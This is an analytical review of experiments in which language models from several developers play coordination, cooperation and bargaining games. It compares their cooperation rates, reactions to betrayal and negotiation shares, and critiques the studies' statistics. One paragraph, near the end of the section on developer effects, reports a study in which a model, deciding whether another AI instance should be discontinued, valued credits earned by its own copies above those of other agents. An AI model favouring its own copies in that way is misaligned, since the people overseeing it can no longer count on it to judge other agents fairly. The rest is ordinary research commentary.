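Models can agree with their partner models and still be poor substitutes for people. Aharon and colleagues compared models with earlier results from about 50 people in Amsterdam and about 50 in Nottingham, who had answered multiple-choice questions with and without an incentive to match. The seven open models in the main comparison were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions when the task was to match or guess a partner's choice.

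One Nottingham question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. When people tried to match, they mostly chose money and agreed 87 percent of the time. When models tried to match, they most often chose chocolate and agreed 54 percent of the time, slightly less than when they were just picking. On another question, people usually chose the year 2000 from a list of mostly earlier years, while many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime.

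More reasoning didn't solve the problem. With more reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B often wrote a longer explanation and then chose the first option, even though the options were in random order. Prompting the models to answer as someone from Nottingham raised their agreement to the human level or above. This method helps models match a particular group of people, but it pushes all the models toward the same answers, so it could make a mixed pool of models less varied.

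The human results in the main experiment also depend on who took part. In the matching version, half of the Americans named New York, and nearly half named Ford as the car manufacturer. More than a third chose November, probably because they took part on November 24. The models mostly chose Paris, Toyota and January. People from another country or on another date would probably have had different focal points, and a group from many countries might have agreed less. The human rates of 14, 31 and 4 percent are a useful comparison, but not a fixed measure of how varied people are.

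### From naming a city to bargaining

In a matching game, both players want the same thing and don't care which answer they agree on, whereas most bargaining involves a conflict over who gets what. Two models that both name Paris may still make very different offers, or respond differently when the other side breaks a promise. Each question in the main experiment was a single round, so it couldn't measure response profiles. Coordination games make up only a small part of broader tests, such as Affonso's set of 38 games.

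Aharon and colleagues also used a game closer to bargaining. Two players see discs of different values on a board, and each separately assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they agree about a disc, the player they both named gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Each player wants more discs but can lose value by claiming too many.

When models' choices were matched with recorded human ones, GPT-OSS-120B behaved much like a simple cooperative strategy that gives each disc to the nearest player. Without special instructions, Llama and Qwen models were slightly less cooperative and earned slightly more. Model families can therefore differ a little in how much they claim, but these models never played one another, so the experiment can't show how a mixed pool would bargain.

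These results may also be out of date. Ballestero and colleagues collected their main data in November 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the leading models they tested. Sinishaw and colleagues used more recent models but paired each one only with copies of itself, so their results can't show whether current models from different companies would still agree as often as the 2025 models did.

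## Game batteries: where developers' models agree and where they differ

A game battery is a set of many games given to the same models. Researchers can use one to see how a partner treats an agent that has just helped or betrayed it. In April 2026, Affonso published results from a battery of 38 games played by 25 models from seven developers.

The games covered cooperation, coordination, fairness, strategic depth, trust, competition, negotiation and risk, and most of them ran for ten rounds. Each prompt included the rules, the number of rounds and the full history of play. The options had neutral labels, such as J and F, which changed from trial to trial so that the wording couldn't lead a model to favor cooperation. Affonso concludes that the models have converged in strategic skill but diverged in how readily they cooperate.

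### Similar skill in coordination and competition

All 25 models coordinated at rates between 0.62 and 0.85, and their strategic depth scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. One of the games used to measure strategic depth was the beauty contest, in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to a set fraction of the average wins. Playing it well requires considering what the other players expect. Competitiveness scores varied less, from 0.28 to 0.38. Affonso found no systematic differences between companies on any of these measures.

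Affonso summarizes the spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth, while the published cooperation rates give about 0.5. This contrast depends partly on scoring, because counting failures instead of successes changes the coefficient. If the average coordination rate were 0.74, for example, a coefficient of 0.06 for successes would become 0.17 for failures. The ranges, which are 23 percentage points for coordination and 70 for cooperation, are a safer comparison.

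Two models can also earn similar scores by playing in different ways. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) compared how four models played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple computer opponents with patterns that a careful player could exploit. They used AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves computer programs, to find a short program that predicted each model's next move. They then adjusted each program's numerical settings to fit the other models and tested how well it predicted their moves.

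The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 were nearly interchangeable. They came within 0.017 of the best program's predictive score, where random guessing scores 0.33. The program for GPT-OSS-120B predicted the other models poorly, and that model's win rate fell as its games went on. GPT 5.1 therefore played more like Google's models than like OpenAI's open model. This supports Affonso's finding of convergence in competitive games, at least among strong models. However, these models may play alike simply because they are competent, since winning depends on spotting the opponent's pattern.

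### The 48-fold gap in cooperation

Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates pool ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games (in which players decide how much to pay into a shared fund) and three other group dilemmas, although Affonso sometimes labels them as rates for the prisoner's dilemma.

The ratio is so large mainly because the lower rate is close to zero. The two models' defection rates differ only 3.5-fold (98.5 against 28.5 percent). The comparison is also between a very small OpenAI model and Anthropic's flagship, while a tester is more likely to choose among models of similar rank. The table shows how much variety other choices of models would give.

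| Models | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three flagships (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6) | 48.4% | 71.5% | 23 points |
| Three full-size OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4) | 23.0% | 53.7% | 31 points |
| All six Anthropic models | 39.3% | 71.5% | 32 points |
| All six Google models | 8.3% | 56.8% | 49 points |
| All eight OpenAI models | 1.5% | 53.7% | 52 points |

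The three flagships span a narrower range than each company's full set of models does, and a narrower range than OpenAI's full-size models alone. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro is within the margin of error.

Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation but reports only company averages and ranges, without a formal test. In a rough calculation from the published rates, developers account for about 40 percent of the variance among the 25 models. Randomly shuffling the company names would still give 25 percent on average, because seven groups always fit some of the differences among 25 models. By an analysis of variance, a share of 40 percent or more would arise by chance over one time in ten. With so few models, this doesn't rule out a real developer effect, but it is weak support for a dominant one.

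### Responses to a partner's last move

Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated right after its partner cooperated and right after its partner defected. The table gives both rates for nine of the models, along with how often their partners cooperated. The last column is a recalculation that assumes partners cooperated half the time.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Partners' cooperation | Model's overall rate | Rate with 50% cooperative partners |
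|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 72% | 71.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 62% | 56.8% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 67% | 56.2% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 68% | 53.7% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 50% | 39.8% | 37% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 56% | 50.3% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 66% | 48.4% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 37% | 19.9% | 18% |
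| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 31% | 1.5% | 2% |

Affonso sorts the models into types. Strict reciprocators, such as Claude Opus 4.6, usually return cooperation and rarely forgive a defection. Grudge-holders, such as Gemini 3 Flash, return cooperation but almost never forgive. Unconditional defectors, such as GPT-5 Nano, defect whatever the partner does. Llama 3.3 70B cooperates more often after a defection than after cooperation. Several other models reciprocate moderately or weakly.

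The difference between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders, which seems to separate Anthropic's models from Google's, is smaller than the names suggest. Affonso counts a model as a grudge-holder if it cooperates more than 60 percent of the time after cooperation and less than 3 percent after defection. GPT-4.1 meets both conditions, yet the paper lists it as a strict reciprocator. The figures for individual models also rest on very few instances of forgiveness. Gemini 3 Pro, a grudge-holder, forgave about 5 defections out of 181, while Claude Opus 4.5, a strict reciprocator, forgave about 7 out of 172.

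The two rates also don't show whether a model holds a grudge. By those rates, tit-for-tat would count as a grudge-holder, although it returns to cooperation as soon as its partner does. To tell tit-for-tat from a real grudge, a tester has to check whether a model cooperates again when a partner that defected earlier starts cooperating.

Llama's reversal may also come from pooling the ten games. Suppose Llama's moves didn't depend on its partner's, and it cooperated 10 percent of the time in one game and 30 percent in another. If its partners cooperated 60 percent of the time in the first game and 20 percent in the second, Llama's pooled cooperation rate would be 15 percent after a partner cooperated and 23 percent after a partner defected. These rates are close to the observed ones, so the reversal needs checking within each game before anyone treats Llama as a rare type of partner.

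The profiles' similarities may matter more to a tester than their types. Of the 25 models, 24 cooperated more after cooperation than after defection, and none cooperated more than about 24 percent of the time after a defection. A pool of all 25 would have included friendly and hostile partners, but none that usually forgave a defection. This is close to partial monoculture, because the averages vary a lot but nearly all the models react to a partner's move in the same direction.

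### Unequal opponents

Affonso tested two groups of models against different opponents. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials planned for each pairing in each game. The nine frontier models played only fixed strategies, each once per game. Claude Haiku 4.5 was in the first group and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second, so when Affonso finds that Anthropic's frontier models cooperate about 30 points more than its budget ones, the effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of the opponents.

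Most models return cooperation, so those with more cooperative partners will score higher. Partners cooperated with Opus 72 percent of the time but with Haiku only 50 percent. If both had faced partners that cooperated half the time, and had responded as they did in the experiment, the gap between them would shrink from 32 points to 12. The same adjustment would shrink the gap between the highest and lowest of the three flagships from 23 points to 14 and leave GPT-5 Nano near zero.

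This recalculation is approximate because it leaves out the first round and assumes that a model reacts only to its partner's latest move. It also removes a real effect of a model's disposition, since a strategy like tit-for-tat cooperates more with a model that cooperates with it. Even so, the published rates clearly don't compare all 25 models on equal terms. The wide ranges for OpenAI and Google are more reliable, because the models at or near both ends of each range were in the first group.

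Giving every model the same opponents avoids most of this problem. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes such a design for four models: DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Each plays ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against tit-for-tat, a random player, a constant cooperator and a constant defector, with 30 runs per condition. The random player is especially useful for measuring responses because its moves don't depend on the model's.

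Affonso's trial counts are another reason for caution. The paper describes 54,560 trials for the first group and about 3,300 for the second, or roughly 57,900 in all, but it reports a total of 51,906. The counts for individual models match the reported total, with 47,969 in the first group and 3,937 in the second, so the first group is about 12 percent short of the stated design. Trials per model in that group range from 1,529 for Qwen 3.5 Flash to 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, although a complete design would give the models similar numbers. If the missing trials were mostly against certain partners or in certain games, their absence could have shifted a model's cooperation rate.

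### The last round

Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in 56 to 59 percent of last rounds, compared with the 10 to 20 percent that Affonso cites for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 percent of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano had hardly cooperated in any round, so its rate had little room to fall at the end.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as an end in itself, while Gemini 3 Pro builds trust and then exploits it. A simpler reading of the Claude figures is that these models kept reciprocating. If Opus 4.6 responded to its partners in round ten as it did on average, its 57 percent cooperation rate would mean that about 59 percent of them had cooperated in round nine. It would then have cooperated with nearly all of those partners and defected against nearly all the others. Affonso also acknowledges that the Claude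 models may not have been inclined to reason backward from the end of the game.

The models don't divide neatly by developer, either. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 dropped from 47 percent in round nine to 1.5 percent in round ten, much like Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 61 to 32 percent, which puts it between the two patterns.

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against the same scripted partners. These models also differed in the last round, where their behavior ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection, so differences in opponents are unlikely to explain all of the split that Affonso found. A pool of leading models from several companies can therefore offer real variety in how a game ends, even if the models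 behave alike for most of it.

### Changes from one version to the next

Versions of one developer's model can differ from each other as much as they differ from a competitor's models. In Affonso's experiments, cooperation fell across OpenAI's small models, from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini. It rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 percent for Gemini 3.

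Neither trend extends to the companies' larger models. Cooperation rose from 23.0 percent in GPT-5.3 to 48.4 percent in GPT-5.4, and fell from 56.2 percent in Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 percent in Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four models faced only fixed strategies, so the difference between Affonso's two groups can't explain these changes. With changes this large between releases, a tester has little basis for predicting how the next version will behave.

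Affonso warns that a company replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. This is wrong, because the published defection rates are 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini and 94 percent for GPT-5 Mini, less than double. The 33-fold figure is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano. The replacement would still matter in practice, because a partner that cooperates half the time is very different from one that rarely cooperates.

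A model's behavior can change between versions even when its average barely moves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated at almost the same overall rate (69.0 and 70.9 percent), but last-round cooperation rose from 32 percent in the older version to 59 percent in the newer one. Testers who want to repeat an evaluation therefore need to record the exact version of each partner. They can also use older versions to add variety, as long as the developer keeps them available.

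Turning on step-by-step reasoning made less difference than changing the model version. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without reasoning and 39.3 percent with it, while the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 28.5 and 26.5 percent. Haiku's response profiles were also similar with and without reasoning, so a pool of models would gain little from including both configurations, at least in these games.

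### Strategic fingerprints

Affonso's measure of forgiveness combines cases where the partner defected while the model cooperated with cases where both defected, though the two can call for different responses. Payne and Alloui-Cros separate these cases in what they call a strategic fingerprint, the chance that a model cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The table shows the fingerprints from their one tournament that included models from all three companies. Every match in it had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round.

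| Model | After both cooperated | After the partner alone defected | After the model alone defected | After both defected | Overall cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% | 95.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% | 92.5% |

The three models had nearly identical overall rates but responded very differently to a betrayal. Betrayals were so rare in this field that these differences hardly affected the averages. How varied a pool is therefore depends partly on the agent being tested. An agent that always cooperated would have seen almost no difference between the three models, while one that defected now and then would have met a forgiving partner, a fairly forgiving one and a harsh one.

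These are small models from 2025 or earlier. Each tournament ran only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The fingerprints also changed with the setting. When GPT-4o Mini played mostly against classic strategies, with the same 10 percent chance of the match ending after each round, it cooperated after 15.5 percent of betrayals instead of 47.3 percent.

The chance of another round mattered even more. When matches had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both cooperated about 85 to 88 percent of the time against the classic strategies. When that chance rose to 75 percent, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 96 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 2 percent. The gap between them grew from about 2 points to 94, so a tester who used only long games would have judged the pair redundant.

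Affonso also tested both models. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time in Affonso's games, compared with 85 percent in this study's long games, and GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time, compared with 88. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Affonso used ten kinds of game, a known last round and different partners. But Gemini's 57-point difference is more than twice the spread among Affonso's three flagships, so testers can't assume that a model's cooperation rate in one test will hold in another.

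### Different averages, similar reactions

Models with different averages may still react the same way when circumstances change. Before testing newer models, de Melo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Some scripted partners were generous, rewarding cooperation and tolerating some defections. Others were extortionate, cooperating just often enough to keep the model cooperating while taking the larger share. The models also saw a description of each partner's reputation and a picture of its facial expression after every round.

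Claude cooperated most (57 percent) and GPT-4o least (43 percent). Overall, the models cooperated more with partners that were generous, had a good reputation or showed friendly expressions, but they differed in how strongly each cue affected them. De Melo and colleagues measured these effects with partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after the other factors' effects are removed. The value for the partner's strategy was 0.96 for Claude, 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Gemini. Reputation had a much larger effect on GPT-4o (0.66) than on Claude (0.17) or Gemini (0.14).

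The newer reasoning models relied more consistently on strategy and reputation. They also cooperated almost uniformly in a "harmony game", where cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. The older models did not do this reliably. Agreement in games with a clear answer should probably increase as models improve.

Models from different developers can also fail to react to the same change in a game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with several open models, both with fixed partners and with partners who changed between rounds. People cooperated 56 percent of the time with a fixed partner but only 29 percent with changing ones. No model's rate fell by more than 5 points. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, Gemma went from 93 to 88 percent, and Phi rose from 28 to 50 percent. The models come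 from different companies and their average cooperation rates differ widely, but none of them reproduced people's greater caution with strangers.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) makes a more striking claim about common reactions to the language of the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and GPT-4o play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in five languages. They trained a classifier to recognize four strategies from sequences of moves, then used it to label the models' games. The strategies were always cooperating, always defecting, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move that scored well and otherwise switches.

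The models favored different strategies. Win-stay-lose-shift accounted for 47 percent of Llama's strategy labels but 24 percent of Mistral's, and always defecting accounted for 20 percent of Mistral's but 10 percent of GPT-4o's. Yet the languages ranked in much the same order for all four models. Constant defection was most common in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese, while French produced the most cooperative play. Huynh and colleagues conclude that language had a stronger effect than the choice of model. If that is right, translating the prompts would shift all the models in a mixed pool in the same direction, though their averages would still differ.

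The labels are weak evidence for this conclusion, however. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit always cooperating, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift equally well, so the count for each strategy depends on how the researchers handle ties. The main analysis counted every label that fit a game. A separate analysis in an appendix reverses part of the order, with constant defection most common in English and constant cooperation most common in Vietnamese.

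The effect of language also differed between models in a second game from the same study, in which three players, prompted to be cooperative, decided whether to pay into a shared fund. GPT-4o contributed much more often in English than in Vietnamese, but Mistral Large contributed at nearly the same rate in both. Payoff size affected the models differently too, since reducing every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma made GPT-4o more selfish and Mistral less selfish. The language result is therefore a good illustration of how models with different averages can respond to a change in the same way, but there is little evidence that it holds across developers.

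### Developer or individual model?

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) argues in *Not a Monolith* that a model's disposition comes mainly from its developer. The study used one leading model from each of four Chinese companies. Each model wrote strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.4 Mini translated all the strategies into code so that differences in the models' programming skill wouldn't affect the results. The strategies then competed in simulated populations of 12 players, where successful ones spread until only one attitude was left.

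Aggressive strategies took over in 1 percent of the 500 runs for Qwen3-Max, 2 percent for Kimi K2.5, 8 percent for GLM-5.1 and 9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most of these differences are statistically significant, and they hardly changed when a different model translated a sample of the strategies. The differences are good evidence that Chinese developers' models don't all behave alike.

The experiment tested only one model per company, though, so it can't separate the effect of the company from that of the particular model. Zúñiga Bolívar also reports earlier results for two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 2 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 14 percent. These are further apart than any two of the Chinese companies' models. The prompt's wording also affected the results. When it described the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, the figure for Qwen3-Max rose from 1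 to 14 percent, and Kimi K2.5 (18 percent) overtook DeepSeek V4 Pro (13 percent).

A model with a low takeover rate can also produce harsh strategies. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies almost never cooperated, so other strategies punished them and they earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones. GLM-5.1's aggressive strategies cooperated about 30 percent of the time and did better. Qwen3-Max's would be the harsher partners in direct play, even though they lost more often in the simulation. The models were much more alike when asked for cooperative strategies, which in all four cases cooperated fully with one another under the standard prompt.

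Affonso also tested whether the models' written explanations clustered by developer, using silhouette scores. These range from −1 to 1 and are positive when a model's text is closer to that of its own company's models than to that of other companies' models. The overall score was 0.001, which indicates almost no clustering by company. Anthropic's models were an exception, averaging 0.48, while OpenAI's averaged −0.60, so they typically resembled other companies' models more than one another. With Anthropic excluded, models from the same company were no closer together than models from different companies.

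This method compares word frequencies, so it may reflect vocabulary more than strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 used "fairness" 4.7 times per 1,000 words, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano. Still, the result fits the cooperation rates, which were similar across Anthropic's frontier models and varied more across OpenAI's. The developer effect may be strong for one company and nearly absent for another, in which case a single figure would describe a mixed pool poorly.

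Models released since mid-2026 don't divide neatly by company either. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) tested them on tasks about earning credits and deciding whether another AI instance should be discontinued. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, behaved much like OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Claude Fable 5.1 showed a different kind of behavior. When told that the evaluation would be repeated, the other models put more weight on immediate credits. Claude Fable 5.1 instead distinguished between its own copies and other agents, and valued credits its copies earned more highly. In that setting, a tester already using GPT-5.6 Sol would get more variety by adding Claude Fable 5.1 than by adding GLM 5.3, although either would add a second developer.

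Similar behavior in these games may not carry over to bargaining. In Affonso's negotiation games, models that played one another typically demanded between 32 and 51 percent of the prize, and the more cooperative ones didn't demand less.

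## Negotiation experiments between developers' models

Negotiation can reveal differences between models that a choice between cooperating and defecting hides, because each side decides how much to ask for, how quickly to concede and when to accept. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over a supply contract in 9,840 negotiations. Nearly all ended in a deal, but the split between buyer and seller depended heavily on which models were bargaining.

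### The supply contract

A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate how many units the buyer will order and how much it will pay in total. A high-demand buyer expects customers to want about 80 units, and a low-demand buyer about 40. The buyer knows its own type, while the seller knows only that the two types are equally likely.

If a high-demand buyer orders 80 units, it sells about 76 on average because demand sometimes falls short. Those sales bring in about $4,561, leftover units earn nothing, and the 80 units cost $2,400 to make. The two sides therefore have $2,161 to divide, the most that any order size can produce. If the buyer pays $3,400 for the order, it makes $1,161 and the seller makes $1,000, so the buyer's share is 54 percent. With low demand, the best order is 40 units and the two sides have only $961 to divide.

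The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and neither earns anything without a deal. Each side also has a patience number, and every round of delay multiplies its profit by that number. A side with 0.9 loses 10 percent of its profit per round, and a side with 0.4 loses 60 percent. Both models' prompts included all of these facts except the buyer's type, which was only in the buyer's prompt. The prompts didn't specify what to offer.

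Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly from the other side's offers. A high-demand buyer would like to pose as a low-demand one, since a seller who thinks there is less to divide will accept less. In the equilibrium, a low-demand buyer proves its type by ordering slightly fewer than 40 units, because a high-demand buyer would lose too much by ordering so few.

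If the buyer makes the first offer, the seller can accept it immediately. If the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts the offer, while a low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in round two. Deals take one round when the buyer starts and an average of 1.5 when the seller starts, for an overall average of 1.25.

### What the models had in common

In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself 240 times. The pairs agreed in 98.9 percent of negotiations and captured 95.4 percent of the largest possible surplus before discounting for delay. However, they took 2.98 rounds on average, and all nine models were slower than the equilibrium. After discounting, they kept 66.2 percent of the possible surplus, compared with 96.4 percent in the equilibrium.

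All nine models also divided the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient than the buyer, the buyer should have received about 13 percent but got 40 percent on average. When the buyer was much more patient, it should have received about 91 percent but got 71 percent.

The high agreement rate is weak evidence of monoculture, because competent negotiators should nearly always close a deal that benefits both sides. The delays and the tendency toward even splits are better evidence of shared habits, since the payoffs don't justify either. The models may have picked up these habits from text about human bargaining, in which fairness also matters. A tester who wants to know how an impatient agent copes with a partner that fully exploits its impatience is unlikely to find such a partner among these nine models.

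### What separated them

The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus in self-play. Each company's flagship is its strongest model in the experiment, and its baseline model comes from an earlier generation.

| Developer | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 37.9% | GPT-5-mini: 41.9% | GPT-4o-mini: 39.8% | 40% |
| Google | Gemini-3-Pro: 53.9% | Gemini-3-Flash: 51.4% | Gemini-2.5-Flash: 44.3% | 50% |
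| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 91.4% | Qwen3-32B: 66.8% | Qwen2.5-14B: 52.7% | 70% |

In a rough calculation from these nine figures, differences between developers account for about 64 percent of the variance. Only two of the other 279 ways to sort the nine models into three groups of three account for as much. This is stronger evidence of a developer component than Affonso's cooperation rates, although it comes from only three companies.

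Models from the same company differ more than the company averages suggest. Alibaba's models range from 53 to 91 percent, a wider gap than that between the Alibaba and OpenAI averages. Qwen2.5-14B is closer to all three Google models than to either of the other Qwen models. A tester who knew only that a model came from Alibaba could not predict whether two copies of it would split the surplus almost evenly or give nearly all of it to the buyer.

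OpenAI's figures are much closer together, but GPT-4o-mini's is hard to interpret. In 36 percent of its deals, one side, usually the buyer, accepted a contract on which it would lose money on average. Liang and Xu attribute the loss-making deals in their experiment to miscalculated revenue or costs. In one example, where they don't name the model, a low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units, reasoning that this left a small profit, but the units would bring in only about $2,161. GPT-4o-mini's buyer share may therefore reflect poor arithmetic as much as a bargaining style like GPT-5.2's.

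### Why self-play does not predict cross-play

Liang and Xu also paired the three flagships with one another, with each model playing both buyer and seller. All 1,440 negotiations ended in a deal. The next table shows the buyer's share in these negotiations and in the flagships' self-play.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
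| **Gemini-3-Pro buys** | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| **Qwen3-Max buys** | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Gemini-3-Pro took 66.7 percent of the surplus as buyer against the other two companies' flagships, the highest average of the three. Qwen3-Max kept 27.3 percent as seller, the lowest. Reversing the roles within each pair changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. Liang and Xu conclude that a model's bargaining power depends on its opponent.

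The table supports a simpler explanation for most of the pattern. Gemini's average of 66.7 percent includes its purchases from Qwen3-Max, by far the softest seller, while Qwen3-Max's cross-play average can't include purchases from itself. When all three buyers face the same seller, Qwen3-Max gets the largest share every time, which makes it the toughest buyer as well.

A simple formula reproduces all nine figures to within 3 points:

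Buyer's share ≈ 60.7 + buyer's strength + seller's softness

| Model | Strength as buyer | Softness as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −11.6 | −10.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | +1.7 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | +9.9 | +18.2 |

A model's self-play result combines its strength as a buyer with its weakness as a seller, so the two can't be separated from that result alone. About two thirds of the gap between Qwen3-Max's self-play share of 91.4 percent and the average comes from weak selling, and the rest from strong buying. The other two flagships are similar as sellers and differ mainly as buyers, which also can't be determined from their self-play results alone.

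Another experiment, with older models, shows the same problem. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models negotiate the prices of goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings. Each buyer had a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum. All 25 combinations of buyer and seller negotiated over the same 600 items, for 15,000 negotiations. For 400 of the items, there was a price that would benefit both sides.

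DeepSeek-V3 was the most successful buyer in self-play, with 48.5 percent of the surplus, while OpenAI's o3 got 32.3 percent. When both bought from the same five sellers, o3 averaged 47.2 percent and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 35.1 percent. DeepSeek-V3 did well in self-play because it was also the softest seller, and o3 did badly because it was also the toughest. The same kind of formula reproduces the buyer's share in all 25 pairings to within about 4 points.

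A tester who measures each partner only against itself could therefore badly misjudge the pool. An agent would find Qwen3-Max the hardest of the three flagships to sell to and the easiest to buy from. An even split in self-play is no more informative, because two tough negotiators and two soft ones can both end up near the middle. A better test has every partner play both roles against the same few opponents. If the formula holds, the results will also reasonably predict pairings the tester hasn't run. Those predictions could still fail for an unusual agent, such as one trained to exploit a particular weakness.

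These results also resemble partial monoculture. In the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, the buyers' average shares differed, but every buyer got its largest share from DeepSeek and its smallest from o3. The buyers may share a habit, but the pattern could also come from the sellers, since a seller that asks for more and concedes slowly should do better against almost any buyer. To tell the difference, a tester would need to compare the buyers' responses to the same sequence of offers.

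### Another developer or another model

Adding another model from the same company can vary a test's outcomes more than adding a rival's flagship. As the buyer, GPT-5.2 got 37.9 percent of the surplus against a copy of itself, 43.0 percent against Gemini-3-Pro and 52.3 percent against OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini. It got a larger share only against Qwen3-Max, at 66.4 percent. For a tester who already pairs GPT-5.2 as a buyer with itself, adding GPT-5-mini as a seller would change the outcome more than adding Gemini-3-Pro.

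The results from Bergemann and colleagues point the same way. In their experiment, a model's strength predicted its results better than its developer did. The two strongest buyers, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got similar shares of 47.2 and 44.9 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse as buyers, with 34.1 and 24.3 percent, but were practically tied as sellers.

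Two differences between the experiments could explain why the developer seems to matter more in Liang and Xu's. Much of the contrast there comes from Alibaba's models, which Bergemann and colleagues didn't include. The prompts for the price negotiations also advised every model to open aggressively and make smaller concessions over time, which may have reduced differences between companies. Both experiments tested only a few developers, and neither included Anthropic.

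Liang and Xu's prompts may have influenced the split too. The buyer's prompt described its private information as an "advantage", while the seller's prompt described its lack of information as a "disadvantage". A model influenced by this framing would favor the buyer in self-play, as the two larger Qwen models did. Nobody has tested this explanation for their results.

The order of the three companies stayed the same under several changes to the setup. When Liang and Xu removed patience from the prompts, Qwen's buyers still did best in self-play and OpenAI's still did worst. The company patterns also persisted when the models could exchange only numerical offers, so they don't depend entirely on persuasive language. But individual models' results changed, with GPT-5-mini's buyer share rising from 41.9 to 51.3 percent without messages. Liang and Xu expect differences between companies to persist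 in similar settings but warn that the exact shares and rankings will change with new models. All their tests used versions of one supply contract, so they don't show whether Qwen3-Max would also be a soft seller in other kinds of negotiation.

### Developers compared with instructions

The patience numbers are a form of instruction, because whoever writes the prompt can choose them. Liang and Xu attribute to these numbers 90 percent of the variation in surplus division that their design produced. Their analysis compared patience with the model's tier, the buyer's type and who went first, but left out the developer, so the 90 percent figure doesn't measure how much instructions matter relative to the developer. All four factors together explained only 15 percent of the total variation, and patience explained about 14 percent.

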